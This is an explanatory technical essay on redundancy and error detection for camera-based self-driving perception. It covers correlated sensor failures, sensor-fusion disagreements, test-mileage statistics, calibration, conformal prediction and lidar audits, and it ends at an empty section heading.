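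## Whether a second sensor fails independently of the first

Adding lidar or radar to a camera-only car prevents a crash only if the second sensor still works when the cameras fail. How often it keeps working depends on what the sensors have in common.

### Redundancy, diversity and independence

Two channels are redundant if each can do the same job, as when two cameras cover the road ahead. They are diverse if they work in different ways, like a camera and a radar. They are independent if a failure in one doesn't change the other's probability of failing. Two identical cameras side by side are redundant but not independent, since a low sun blinds both. Diversity makes independence more likely but doesn't guarantee it. When a single event or shared weakness makes both channels fail, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

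Suppose that each channel misses an obstacle with probability p. The probability that both miss it is

P(A and B) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. The formula follows from the definition of correlation, which is the excess of joint failures over p² divided by the variance, p(1 − p).

If p is 1 in 10,000 and the channels are independent, both fail 1 time in 100 million. If the correlation is only 0.01, the second term adds 0.01 × 0.0001, and both fail about 1 time in a million, a hundred times as often. With that correlation, once one channel has failed, the other also fails about 1 time in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. A single shared cause behind 1% of each channel's failures is enough to produce a correlation of 0.01.

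### The same mistake in separate programs

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, is the classic warning about assuming that failures are independent. Some engineers hoped to make software very reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and combining the results by vote. Their calculations assumed the programs would fail independently.

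In a test of that assumption, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million more cases. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases. They did so in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight programs failed.

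Students at both universities made some of the same mistakes without copying from each other, because some parts of the problem were harder than others. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers when rounding mattered. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not just when it is zero.

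Knight and Leveson warned that they had tested only one application and that the method might still be useful, though less reliable than the theory predicted. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed it. Driving networks trained by different teams could easily share hard cases too, because an image such as a pale trailer against a bright sky is difficult for any network.

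### Four pairs of channels

| Pair | What can defeat both | What usually defeats only one |
|---|---|---|
| Two networks on one camera | Glare, fog, darkness, a dirty lens, shared training images and labels | A software fault in one network |
| Two overlapping cameras | Low sun, fog, darkness, spray on the windscreen, a shared network | Dirt on one lens, a broken image sensor |
| Camera and radar | Shared training labels, bad calibration, shared fusion software | Glare, fog or darkness (camera); stray reflections (radar) |
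| Camera and lidar | Fog, heavy rain, mud, shared training labels, shared fusion software | Glare or darkness (camera); polished surfaces (lidar) |

A second network on the same camera is the cheapest of these options and probably the least independent. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained pairs of networks to classify handwritten letters and small photographs. The correlation between their errors ranged from 0.57 to 0.74. Changing a network's structure or starting weights made almost no difference. Training the two networks on separate images helped a little, reducing the correlation from 0.71 to 0.58 on the letters.

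At a correlation of 0.6, adding a second network would cut the failure rate only from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 17,000. This calculation is only illustrative, because the tasks were far simpler than driving and the networks made errors on 9% to 34% of the images. More worryingly, the networks shared nearly all the errors they made with high confidence. The correlation was close to 1 on the letters where both networks were most certain, even with separate training images, and fell to about 0.25 where they were least certain. Some of the confident errors may have been mislabelled images. But if driving networks behave the same way, a second one would be least useful against a false surface that the first reports confidently.

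Gottschalk and colleagues also trained networks to avoid each other's mistakes, but pushing the correlation below 0.3 reduced average accuracy from 91% to 72%. Giving five networks views of the same digit from different angles worked better, with an average correlation of about 0.25 and no special training. This is roughly analogous to using overlapping cameras, but nothing in the experiment affected every view at once, as sunlight can. *Synthesizing and Identifying Noise Levels in Autonomous Vehicle Camera Radar Datasets* (2025) describes a car coming out from under a bridge, when sudden light blinds the front camera until its exposure adjusts. A second front camera would probably need to adjust at the same moment.

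Radar has the least in common with a camera physically, because it needs no light and its waves pass through fog. But if a single network fuses their signals, a fault in that network affects both, so the car has overlapping sensors but no independent channels, as *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) includes calibration and timing in its classification of sensor faults, and these are also shared causes of failure. If the clocks of two healthy sensors differ by a tenth of a second, their positions for a car approaching at 30 m/s will differ by three metres.

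Training labels can cause a camera and a lidar to fail together even when both sensors work properly. A camera network trained on lidar recordings learns lidar's failure to detect glass, so both may report free space at a glass wall. Counting sensors does not reveal this shared failure, and *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the failure conditions it covers.

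### Mobileye's shortcut

Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, tries to keep its two sensing channels separate. One uses only cameras and the other only radar and lidar, and each builds its own complete model of the surroundings. According to its *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020), the company was then running a separate development fleet for each. Its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, compared the arrangement to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely both are to crash at once.

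Mobileye calculates the chance of missing an object by multiplying each channel's chance of missing it, so it can test each channel to a much lower standard than the whole car has to meet. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* puts the requirement at tens of thousands of hours of data, compared with hundreds of millions for a car that fuses its sensors early.

Two independent channels can meet a target of one failure in 100 million hours if each fails no more than once in 10,000 hours. If their failures have a correlation of 0.01, however, the two channels would fail together about once in a million hours. To reach the target, each would have to fail no more than once in a million hours, and testing for that rate would again take millions of hours.

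Mobileye's researchers acknowledge that independence is only approximate. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) allows joint failures to be up to c times as frequent as p², the rate if they were independent, and says that fog, heavy rain and snow seem to cause errors in both cameras and lidar. If p is 1 in 10,000, a correlation of 0.01 between failures makes c about 100. Mobileye's design removes one important common cause, early fusion, and a channel that can drive alone is useful when the other breaks. But to justify multiplying the two channels' failure rates, the company needs evidence that c is small.

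Gottschalk and colleagues calculated that proving a sufficiently low correlation between sensor failures takes about as much data as testing the complete system directly, because only joint failures can reveal the correlation and a good system has very few of them. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, reached the same conclusion at NASA about separately written programs. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that using different kinds of sensor reduces common causes of failure without eliminating them, and that the available data often can't support a reliable model of joint failures.

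### A measured correlation between cameras and lidar

The correlation is easier to measure where failures are common. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on the same nuScenes recordings and checked which of them found each of 187,544 labelled objects. Their counts imply the following correlations:

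| Distance | Camera missed | Lidar missed | Both missed | Both, if independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |

The lidar detector found 60% of all objects but only 42% of those the camera detector missed, which was still a substantial help. The camera also helped the lidar, mostly with small objects. The camera detector was the only one to find 16.8% of traffic cones and 13.7% of pedestrians, compared with 2.9% of trucks.

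These figures do not measure the correlation between dangerous failures. Many of the missed objects were far away, partly hidden or irrelevant to the car's path, and neither sensor can see an object behind a wall. Both detectors were also trained on the same dataset. Mobileye's c, the ratio of joint misses to the number expected under independence, is only about 1.5, but this is not reassuring because, with miss rates this high, c could not exceed 1.9 even if the camera missed every object that the lidar missed. At a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, c could reach 10,000.

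Cao and colleagues did not examine weather or lighting. Glare would probably lower the correlation, because it mainly affects the camera, and fog would probably raise it. A single average across these conditions would then hide this difference, which matters most when choosing a second sensor.

### When the sensors disagree

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that extra sensors do harm even when they work. In August 2025, after the head of Uber asked why Tesla did not add a $500 lidar, Musk replied that lidar and radar "reduce safety due to sensor contention", Teslarati reports. His central question, quoted by Futurism, was "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?"

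Suppose each sensor misses 1 in 10,000 real obstacles and reports a false one on 1 in 10,000 clear stretches of road, and the correlation between the two sensors' errors is 0.01 for both kinds of error.

| Rule | Missed obstacles | Needless braking |
|---|---|---|
| Use the camera alone | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Brake if either sensor reports an obstacle | About 1 in a million | About 1 in 5,000 |
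| Brake only if both report it | About 1 in 5,000 | About 1 in a million |

Neither simple rule reduces both missed obstacles and needless braking. Requiring both sensors to agree makes the car twice as likely to miss an obstacle as with the camera alone. The Tesla in the 2016 Williston crash had a rule of this kind for objects it could not classify. Braking when either sensor reports an obstacle doubles needless braking, or more than doubles it if the second sensor is worse than the camera. Because clear road is far more common than obstacles, most of the extra braking would be needless. If engineers respond by steadily reducing the second sensor's influence, the car ends up relying on the camera alone but still has the extra parts to maintain and software to test. For a company with a very good camera network and a poor radar, removing the radar could be safer.

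Musk says Tesla became safer after it stopped using radar. But Tesla's experience was with older car radars, which have poor vertical resolution and can confuse a bridge over the road with a stationary vehicle on it. Lidar measures height well, so the result may not apply to lidar. Electrek reports that Tesla engineers tried to persuade Musk to keep radar and that he overruled them.

The best reply to Musk is that disagreement between sensors is useful information. If the camera shows open road and the lidar shows an object, at least one is wrong, and the car can slow down while it takes more measurements. A camera-only car would continue at full speed without any sign of an error. Removing sensors also doesn't eliminate ambiguity, because overlapping cameras and successive images can conflict too.

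When only the lidar detects an obstacle, whether the car should brake depends on how often such detections are correct. If 1 in 100 is correct, the car brakes needlessly 99 times for each real obstacle. Braking is still worthwhile if hitting an obstacle does more than 99 times as much harm as braking needlessly. It probably does far more, since NHTSA's phantom-braking inquiry identified no collisions, although human drivers cut many of those events short. If only 1 detection in a million were correct, Musk would have a much better case.

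Fusion software can also vary how much it relies on each sensor, favoring radar in fog and the camera for a distant traffic cone. In tests by Cao and colleagues, the camera detector scored 55.0 out of 100 and the lidar detector 65.5, while four detectors that fused the two scored between 67.3 and 72.1. When the team gave one of the fused detectors a map of how reliable each sensor had been at each distance and direction, adjusted for the density of lidar points, its score rose from 68.5 to 69.6. A map filled with random values lowered the score to 68.3, so a bad weighting rule can make detection worse, though here only slightly. These results contradict the idea that combining sensors generally makes perception worse, although average detection scores don't measure safety.

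Waymo's executives describe its sensors in two ways that don't quite match. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs its onboard engineering, told Fortune (2025) that lidar and radar are "an additional safety net". A year later, Dolgov said that the sensors are complementary and "not backups to each other", as quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*. Complementary sensors can produce a better picture together than any one of them could alone. But if the software needs all of them to recognise an obstacle, the others may not be able to make up for the loss of one. Possenti and colleagues add that fusion can mask a failing sensor without identifying it.

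Recordings from cars with both kinds of sensor could settle much of the dispute. For each type of weather and light, a company would count the obstacles in the car's path that only the lidar detected, the false obstacles that only the lidar reported, and the obstacles that both missed. Engineers could then replay the recordings with different fusion rules and weigh the collisions each rule avoids against the needless braking it causes. Mobileye is well placed to publish such counts, since it has two complete channels to compare.

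A fusion rule needs testing on a real car as well as on recordings. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) added 72 kinds of disturbance, such as snow, glare and noise, to camera and lidar data, first in recordings and then in a moving Volkswagen. Some camera disturbances that had barely changed the results on recordings made the car drive unstably. Lidar disturbances mainly caused missed detections, but the drop in detections was a poor predictor of whether the car would fail. The camera and lidar driving systems differed in much more than their sensors, so the study doesn't show which sensor is safer.

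### Lidar as a simple checker

A second channel can just look for obstacles that the main system has missed, which is much simpler than driving the car. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) designed such a checker using a lidar and a short geometric calculation with no neural network.

The lidar's lasers are stacked vertically, so each direction gives a column of points that starts on the road near the car. The software calculates the slope between each pair of neighbouring points in the column. The slope is close to zero on a flat road and close to 90 degrees on the back of a lorry. If it changes by more than 10 degrees, the software marks the upper point as part of an obstacle. The software doesn't try to identify the obstacle, because the car needs only the obstacle's distance and the stretch of road it blocks to avoid a collision.

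The checker compares its obstacles with the neural network's list. If it finds one that the list does not cover, and the car could reach it before stopping, the checker overrides the main system and brakes. Because the calculation is simple, Bansal and colleagues could work out the smallest obstacle it will detect at each distance. From that they derived a maximum safe speed:

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

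Here a is the car's braking deceleration, L the computing delay and D the distance available for stopping. In the simulation, the limit was 17.7 m/s (64 km/h) for a stopping distance of about 21 metres. When obstacles were deliberately deleted from the neural network's output, the car avoided collisions below that speed as well as if it had braked from the start. The guarantee covers stationary obstacles above a set height, but not a car that pulls out from a side road.

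The team also ran the geometric detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's dataset. Of 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk, an automatic comparison flagged 163 as possible misses. The team inspected these and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a vehicle the software had split in two, leaving no real misses. This is encouraging, but even if the 7,565 cases were independent, zero misses would be compatible with a miss rate of 1 in 2,500. Many of the cases were the same vehicle in successive scans, so the evidence is weaker than that.

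This kind of checker should share few failures with a camera network, because an object's unfamiliar appearance doesn't affect the geometry. A trailer that looks like sky still produces a column of lidar points rising at nearly 90 degrees. The guarantee depends on the laser's echo returning, so it doesn't cover glass. In fog, the car must slow down to match the lidar's shorter range. The analysis of the smallest detectable obstacle also leaves out false alarms. Musk's objection applies most strongly here, because a checker that can brake the car could cause many needless stops.

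An imaging radar is the most promising replacement for lidar as the second sensor. AEE Mobility's *Mobileye* describes one that makes half a million detections a second and can recognise a stationary vehicle under a bridge. Radar would also share fewer causes of failure with a camera than lidar does. But the OT128 lidar measures seven times as many points a second, and a radar used to check the camera would need its own proof of the smallest obstacle it can detect at each distance.

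Stereo matching without a neural network is another candidate, and Bansal and colleagues cite earlier work that used it to find obstacles at long range. It could catch a surface that a network had learned to ignore, at least at city speeds, where its distance error is small. Where it finds no match, as on a blank trailer, the car would have to treat the space as unknown and slow down. But stereo cameras need the same light as the cameras they are checking, so in glare or darkness a car with only cameras would still depend on degradation detection, the function NHTSA is investigating at Tesla.

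## Testing and monitoring a black-box scene model

A car without a second type of sensor needs another way to detect errors in the scene it builds from camera images. Engineers can test the network before release and monitor it while the car drives. Both are harder than for ordinary software because the network is largely a black box. Engineers can see the images that go in and the scene that comes out, but they can't tell from the numbers computed in between why the network produced that scene.

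With plain stereo matching, an engineer can check the code against the depth formula Z = fB/d. A network like DVGT has no such formula, and nobody has written down which 3D scene each possible set of images should produce, so engineers can only check it against examples. None of its 1.7 billion parameters holds a rule about trailers that someone could correct. Engineers usually respond to a bad output by adding training examples and retraining, which changes many parameters together, so a new version that handles billboards better may handle trailers worse.

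### Whether the car acts on the scene that engineers see

A 3D view of the scene helps engineers understand a driving decision only if the decision depended on that geometry. Tesla's system probably generates its Gaussian output too late to use in driving decisions, and a newer network produces no point map while driving.

*VLGA* (Yao, Kurra and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-part driving network developed at Uber AV Labs and the University of Virginia. One part handles language and the general meaning of the scene, one finds vehicles, lanes and occupied space, one handles dense geometry, and one plans the path. DVGT-2 supplies the geometry part with 12,240 tokens from six cameras, and the planning part draws on these tokens through attention. During training, a small decoder turns the tokens into a point map with a confidence value for each pixel, and the loss compares the map with lidar.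 The developers discard the decoder after training, so the tokens still influence the driving but nothing converts them into positions in metres.

Engineers can still inspect the boxes, lanes and occupancy from the second part, though these are much coarser. They could also keep the decoder and run it on recorded drives, but the decoded scene would only show what the tokens contain, not what the planner used. The car might fail to brake for a trailer that appears correctly in the decoded scene, or brake for one that is missing from it. On nuScenes, adding the geometry part and its training loss cut the average path error from 0.539 to 0.524 metres and the collision rate from 0.169% to 0.136%, so most of the driving ability did not come from the geometry.

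A better test would be to change the geometry and see whether the planned path changes. For example, engineers could blank out the tokens that cover a trailer in a recorded scene. If the path stays the same, the car was not relying on those tokens.

### How many miles a test needs

Because engineers can't check the network by reading it, they have to count its failures. Suppose that it fails with probability p in each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

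(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and therefore p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a network detects all of 30,000 trailers, its miss rate is probably below 1 in 10,000. The trailers must be separate, because 30,000 images of one parked trailer amount to little more than a single trial. The estimate uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which is close when p is small.

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, applied this calculation to whole cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so p is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car's rate is no higher, the car would have to drive

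n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 2.996/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. More frequent events need fewer miles, and proving that a car is better than human drivers needs far more:

| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
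| Rate 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row assumes that the car really is 20% better and gives the test an 80% chance of showing it.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not drive these distances before releasing their cars. Fleets have since grown, and at its November 2026 rate of 6 million miles a week, Waymo covers 275 million miles in about 46 weeks. Small fleets still face the problem. Even if nobody died in Tesla's first million miles without a safety monitor, the upper bound under the 3/n rule would be three deaths per million miles, about 275 times the human rate.

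A car twice as safe as human drivers would also probably fail the 275-million-mile test, because it has a 78% chance of at least one death over that distance.

### What a software update does to the evidence

The 3/n rule assumes that p stays the same during the test. A retrained network has a new p, so strictly the count starts again from zero. A company that drove 6 million miles a week and updated its software every six weeks would collect only 36 million miles on each version. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires all the test miles to come from the same version. It treats data from earlier versions as doubtful support for a claim about a machine-learning component, because nobody can explain well enough how the component works.

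Discarding all the miles driven before an update seems wasteful, since most updates probably change little. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked out how much of that evidence an assessor can keep. The assessor states only the beliefs they can justify, and the calculation uses the least favourable probabilities consistent with those beliefs. In one example, the assessor starts 90% confident that a car is 100 times as safe as human drivers. The assessor then needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers.

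After the company updates the software, the new version needs no further miles if the assessor is certain that it is no worse than the old one. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs another 19 million miles, and at 80% confidence it needs another 170 million.

The new version could need more miles than the old one did because the assessor has a weaker belief about it. The assessor strongly believed in the original design, but believes only that the new version is probably no worse. For a black box, even 99% confidence in that is hard to justify. A simulator or a set of recordings can show that a new version does better on average, but the doubt is about rare scenes, which may be missing from both.

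Later work by some of the same researchers covers a change of season. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculated that 1,000 failure-free winter driving scenarios could replace only about 120 summer ones, even if one were 90% confident that summer driving was no more dangerous. The software stayed the same in their example, and they left updates to future work.

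Failure records also need enough detail to distinguish false alarms from missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that a log that counts failures without this distinction can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. A log of "geometry errors" would have this problem if it counted invented and erased obstacles together. They also point out that an intervention can remove the evidence. If a car brakes and nothing happens, engineers have to work out what would have happened without braking to tell whether the alarm was false.

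### Confidence scores

A car on the road has no ground-truth labels to compare its reconstructed scene with. The easiest way to monitor the scene is to use the confidence values that many reconstruction networks already produce. DVGT's values, for example, can be converted into expected errors in metres. A network is calibrated if its actual errors match the expected errors on average.

Deng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models*, checked this for seven networks, including DUSt3R and VGGT, on 13 datasets. The values were moderately good at ranking pixels. Within an image, the correlation between the order of the predicted errors and the order of the actual ones was typically 0.43, where 1 would be perfect. But the predicted errors were too small. In the median case they were off by a factor of 2.4. These are the results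 for the five networks that learned directly from reference geometry:

| Network | Actual error ÷ predicted error, least confident pixels | Actual error ÷ predicted error, most confident pixels | Points inside the network's 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUSt3R | 1.3 | 3.2 | 71% |
| MonST3R | 1.7 | 3.2 | 50% |
| CUT3R | 2.0 | 7.6 | 40% |
| St4RTrack | 2.3 | 6.1 | 40% |
| MASt3R | 2.1 | 15.2 | 29% |

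All five networks underestimated their errors most where their confidence was highest, which is where a car that uses confidence to decide how much room to leave would leave the least.

A new confidence output trained for DUSt3R became well calibrated on the training images but stayed overconfident on new scenes. The network learns how large its errors are on the training scenes, but its errors on new scenes are larger, so longer training would not have fixed the overconfidence.

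Deng and colleagues corrected the predicted errors by replacing each error σ with kσᵇ, where k and b are constants fitted to labelled data. With constants taken from other datasets, the median mismatch fell from 2.4 to 1.35. With constants fitted to the same dataset, the 90% ranges contained about 90% of the points overall, but coverage was off by more than five percentage points in two-thirds of the scenes, and a car can crash in any one of them. Only one of the 13 datasets, KITTI, was recorded from a real car, and DVGT was not among the networks, so the figures for current driving networks may be better or worse.

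Even a perfectly calibrated network can miss a trailer. In the earlier example, 999 of every 1,000 pale patches above the horizon were sky. A network that gives every such patch a 99.9% probability of being sky is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for the trailer as for the sky.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses measured errors to set the size of a range around each prediction. Engineers collect n labelled calibration examples that the network has not trained on. For each one they compute a score s, such as the actual error divided by the predicted error. They choose an acceptable share of misses, α, and set the threshold τ to the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score. For a new input x, the prediction is the set C(x) of all answers y whose score is no higher than τ. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real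 Shift* (2026) gives the resulting guarantee, in which the upper limit also requires that no two scores tie:

1 − α ≤ P(y ∈ C(x)) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

With 999 examples and an α of 0.05, τ is the 950th smallest score. Suppose τ is 3, and the network places a van 30 metres away with a predicted error of 0.5 metres. The range is then 28.5 to 31.5 metres, and the planner can brake as if the van were at 28.5.

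The guarantee holds however poor the network is, but a worse network gets wider ranges. *Repairing Shape-Prior Shortcuts in Long-Range Single-Shot Fringe Projection Profilometry* (2026), a paper on measuring shapes with projected light, notes that even a rough uncertainty score is enough, since the calibration step corrects its scale.

However, the guarantee holds only if the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to arrive in any order. The new score is then equally likely to fall at any place in the ranking, so it falls at or below the 950th place at least 95% of the time. If engineers calibrate on dry days and the car drives into fog, the new scores will tend to fall near the top of the ranking and the guarantee no longer applies. Calibrating on simulated images and driving on real roads has the same effect.

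The guarantee is also an average over scenes. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026), which uses conformal prediction to forecast the space that moving objects will occupy, states that its guarantee does not hold for a given scene. If nine-tenths of driving is on clear days and the rest is in fog, a 95% guarantee could mean 99% coverage on the clear days and 59% in the fog. Deng and colleagues tried four published refinements that give more weight to calibration images resembling the current one, but none increased the number of scenes with the right coverage.

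Guaranteeing a low miss rate takes a lot of calibration data. For a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, the formula requires at least 9,999 examples, and with exactly that many, τ is the largest score in the set. The method also gives ranges only for objects on the software's list. In *Predictive Semantic Safety*, if the prediction for an object is invalid, the software treats the object as possibly being anywhere, which is a sensible precaution. But a trailer that the network mistakes for sky may never get onto the list, in which case the guarantee doesn't cover it.

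### Detecting unfamiliar images

A monitor that recognised unfamiliar scenes could signal when the car's calibration should not be trusted. Hornauer, Holzbock and Belagiannis (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Monocular Depth Estimation*, built one for depth networks. A separate decoder reconstructs the input image from the depth network's internal features. Because the decoder is trained only on familiar images, it should reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly, so the monitor flags a scene when the image and its reconstruction differ greatly. In their tests, this worked better than existing uncertainty estimates.

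Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the usual methods have a basic flaw. Many measure whether an image produces unusual features inside a network, but the network has learned only the features its task required. The team trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. A standard detector scored 0.537 at telling the dogs from the familiar images, where 0.5 is guessing, because the dogs' features overlapped heavily with those of the cats. A blank trailer could cause the same problem in a depth network. If its features resemble those of sky, the monitor will rate it as highly familiar.

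Confidence can be misleading for unfamiliar objects too. *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2025) found that an existing occupancy network, CGFormer, often detected animals and rubbish bags but mislabelled them as bicycles or motorcycles with high confidence.

A car's monitoring system also has to detect when the car has missed something, which is a different task from detecting an unfamiliar scene. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested both on everyday photographs of people. Its object detector found 64.3% of the people. After three standard methods for detecting unfamiliar images rejected suspicious photographs, the detector still found only about 65% of the people in the remaining ones.

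The team's own monitor raised the figure to 84.5%. It learns from examples of the detector's misses. It compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network, and rejects the photograph when the two don't match. In rain, snow and fog its advantage was smaller. It reached 71.4%, compared with about 68% for the standard methods.

This is an improvement, but the detector still missed more than 15% of the people in photographs the monitor accepted. The team set the monitor's false-alarm rate at 5%. In a car that processes ten images a second, that would average one false alarm every two seconds, so the software would have to combine alarms over time before slowing the car.

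### Consistency across views and time

Software can look for errors without labels by comparing the network's outputs with each other. If a parked van is 35 metres away and the car drives 5 metres towards it, the van should then be 30 metres away. If the network gives 34, at least one of the three numbers is wrong. Two cameras with overlapping views should likewise put the van in the same place. The software can also use the predicted geometry to work out where each pixel should appear in the next image and check that the colours match.

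These checks are good at catching errors that come and go, such as a false surface caused by blur in a single image. If a network erased an object in 1% of images, independently each time, the chance of it erasing the object in five images in a row would be 1 in 10 billion. The calculation does not apply if the same cause produces the error in all five images.

Suppose that a trailer with a blank, pale side blocks the road 60 metres ahead, and the network classifies the side as sky. Images from two front cameras produce the same result, so comparing the views reveals no error. After the car drives 10 metres, the software predicts pale pixels in the same place, because sky is too distant to shift in the image. The prediction matches the new image because the middle of the trailer looks the same from 50 metres as from 60. The network classifies the side as sky again, and the error passes these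 checks as the car gets closer.

The trailer's outline does provide a clue, because it expands as the car approaches, which real sky would not do. If the trailer is 14 metres long and the camera has a focal length of 1,250 pixels, the trailer spans about 292 pixels at 60 metres and 350 at 50, so each end moves outwards by about 29 pixels. A check that tracks outlines could catch this, but one that averages over the whole image probably would not, because the mismatch is confined to narrow strips at the object's edges, where depth maps often have errors anyway.

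Agreement is even weaker evidence when a network combines several images. DVGT computes the point maps for all its images together, so one mistake can affect all of them in the same way. VLGA's training loss treats each moment separately, and Yao and colleagues suggest adding a term for consistency over time. That could make VLGA more accurate, but training for consistency also makes errors more consistent and so harder to catch. VLGA outputs no point map in the car, so a monitor would have to use its internal activations, as *TRIM* (2026) does for 3D object detection.

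### What a proof can cover

The methods so far give evidence from samples, whereas formal verification aims to prove that a property holds for every input in a defined set. One common technique tracks the range of values that each part of the network can produce. If one part calculates 2x − y, and x and y both lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the result must lie between 0.2 and 0.8. Repeating this through all the layers gives guaranteed limits on the output.

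The limits tend to become too loose to be useful in a deep network, because the simplest version ignores how values depend on each other. It would give x − x a range from −0.2 to 0.2, although the answer is always zero. More exact methods split the problem into cases according to whether each neuron is active, but n neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases.

Exact proofs have therefore worked best on small networks. The standard example is a set of 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 neurons. Researchers have proved properties of these networks, such as how they respond to a distant, slow aircraft. Researchers can also prove properties of some image classifiers with millions of parameters, but usually only for very small changes to one image, such as a change in brightness of less than 1%. There appears to be no such proof for a driving reconstruction network of DVGT's size.

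Better provers would raise the size limit but would not supply the missing specification. A prover might show that no tiny change in brightness can move a van by more than half a metre in the output. If the network mistakes a trailer for sky, the same kind of proof would show that the mistake persists under every such change. Proving that the network never erases a trailer would first require a mathematical definition of the set of all images that contain one.

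One way round this is to prove properties of the rest of the car. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) combines conformal limits on perception errors with a proof of how the system behaves within those limits. The result depends on new scenes resembling the calibration data. Engineers can also apply conventional verification to simple safety components that contain no neural network, such as the geometric lidar checker. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this could justify an assessor's strong initial belief that a car is safe.

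### Audits with lidar-equipped reference cars

To find an error that every camera view shares, engineers need a measurement that doesn't come from the cameras. Every car could carry a lidar checker to provide one, but it would be cheaper to use the small fleet of reference cars suggested earlier, whose lidar only records. After each drive, software runs the network on the images and searches for groups of lidar points well in front of the surface the network predicted.

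Zuo and colleagues filtered DVGT's training labels in a similar way, but they judged each image by the share of its lidar points for which the depth network also gave a distance. This works for detecting a missing trailer, which covers many points, but not for small objects. If 3,000 lidar points fall within an image and the network erases a pedestrian who accounts for 20 of them, the share falls only to 99.3%.

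Audits have a big advantage over road mileage, because the recordings stay useful after a software update. The images and lidar distances don't depend on the software, so engineers can run each new version on all the old drives and count its errors within days. But they need to keep some drives back. If they choose each version by its results on the same recordings, those results will come to overstate its accuracy, as probably happened with Lao Siji's simulator score. Changing the camera also makes the old images less relevant, and replaying a drive can't show where a new version would have steered.

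The audit also has lidar's blind spots, so it can miss errors at glass walls, in thick fog and on distant objects that few laser pulses hit.

Rare errors are the hardest to find. A hundred reference cars that each drive 200 miles a day cover 7.3 million miles a year. They would meet an error that occurs once in 100,000 miles about 73 times, but they would have only a 14% chance of meeting one that occurs once in 50 million miles. If Tesla's 1.3 million cars each drove 10,000 miles a year with the software on, the rarer error would occur about 260 times a year. The company could improve the odds of finding it by sending reference cars to places where customers often brake or take over. But if a network erases an obstacle outside the car's path, the driver has no reason to react, so the company gets no sign of the error.

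## How a safety case would treat hallucinated geometry

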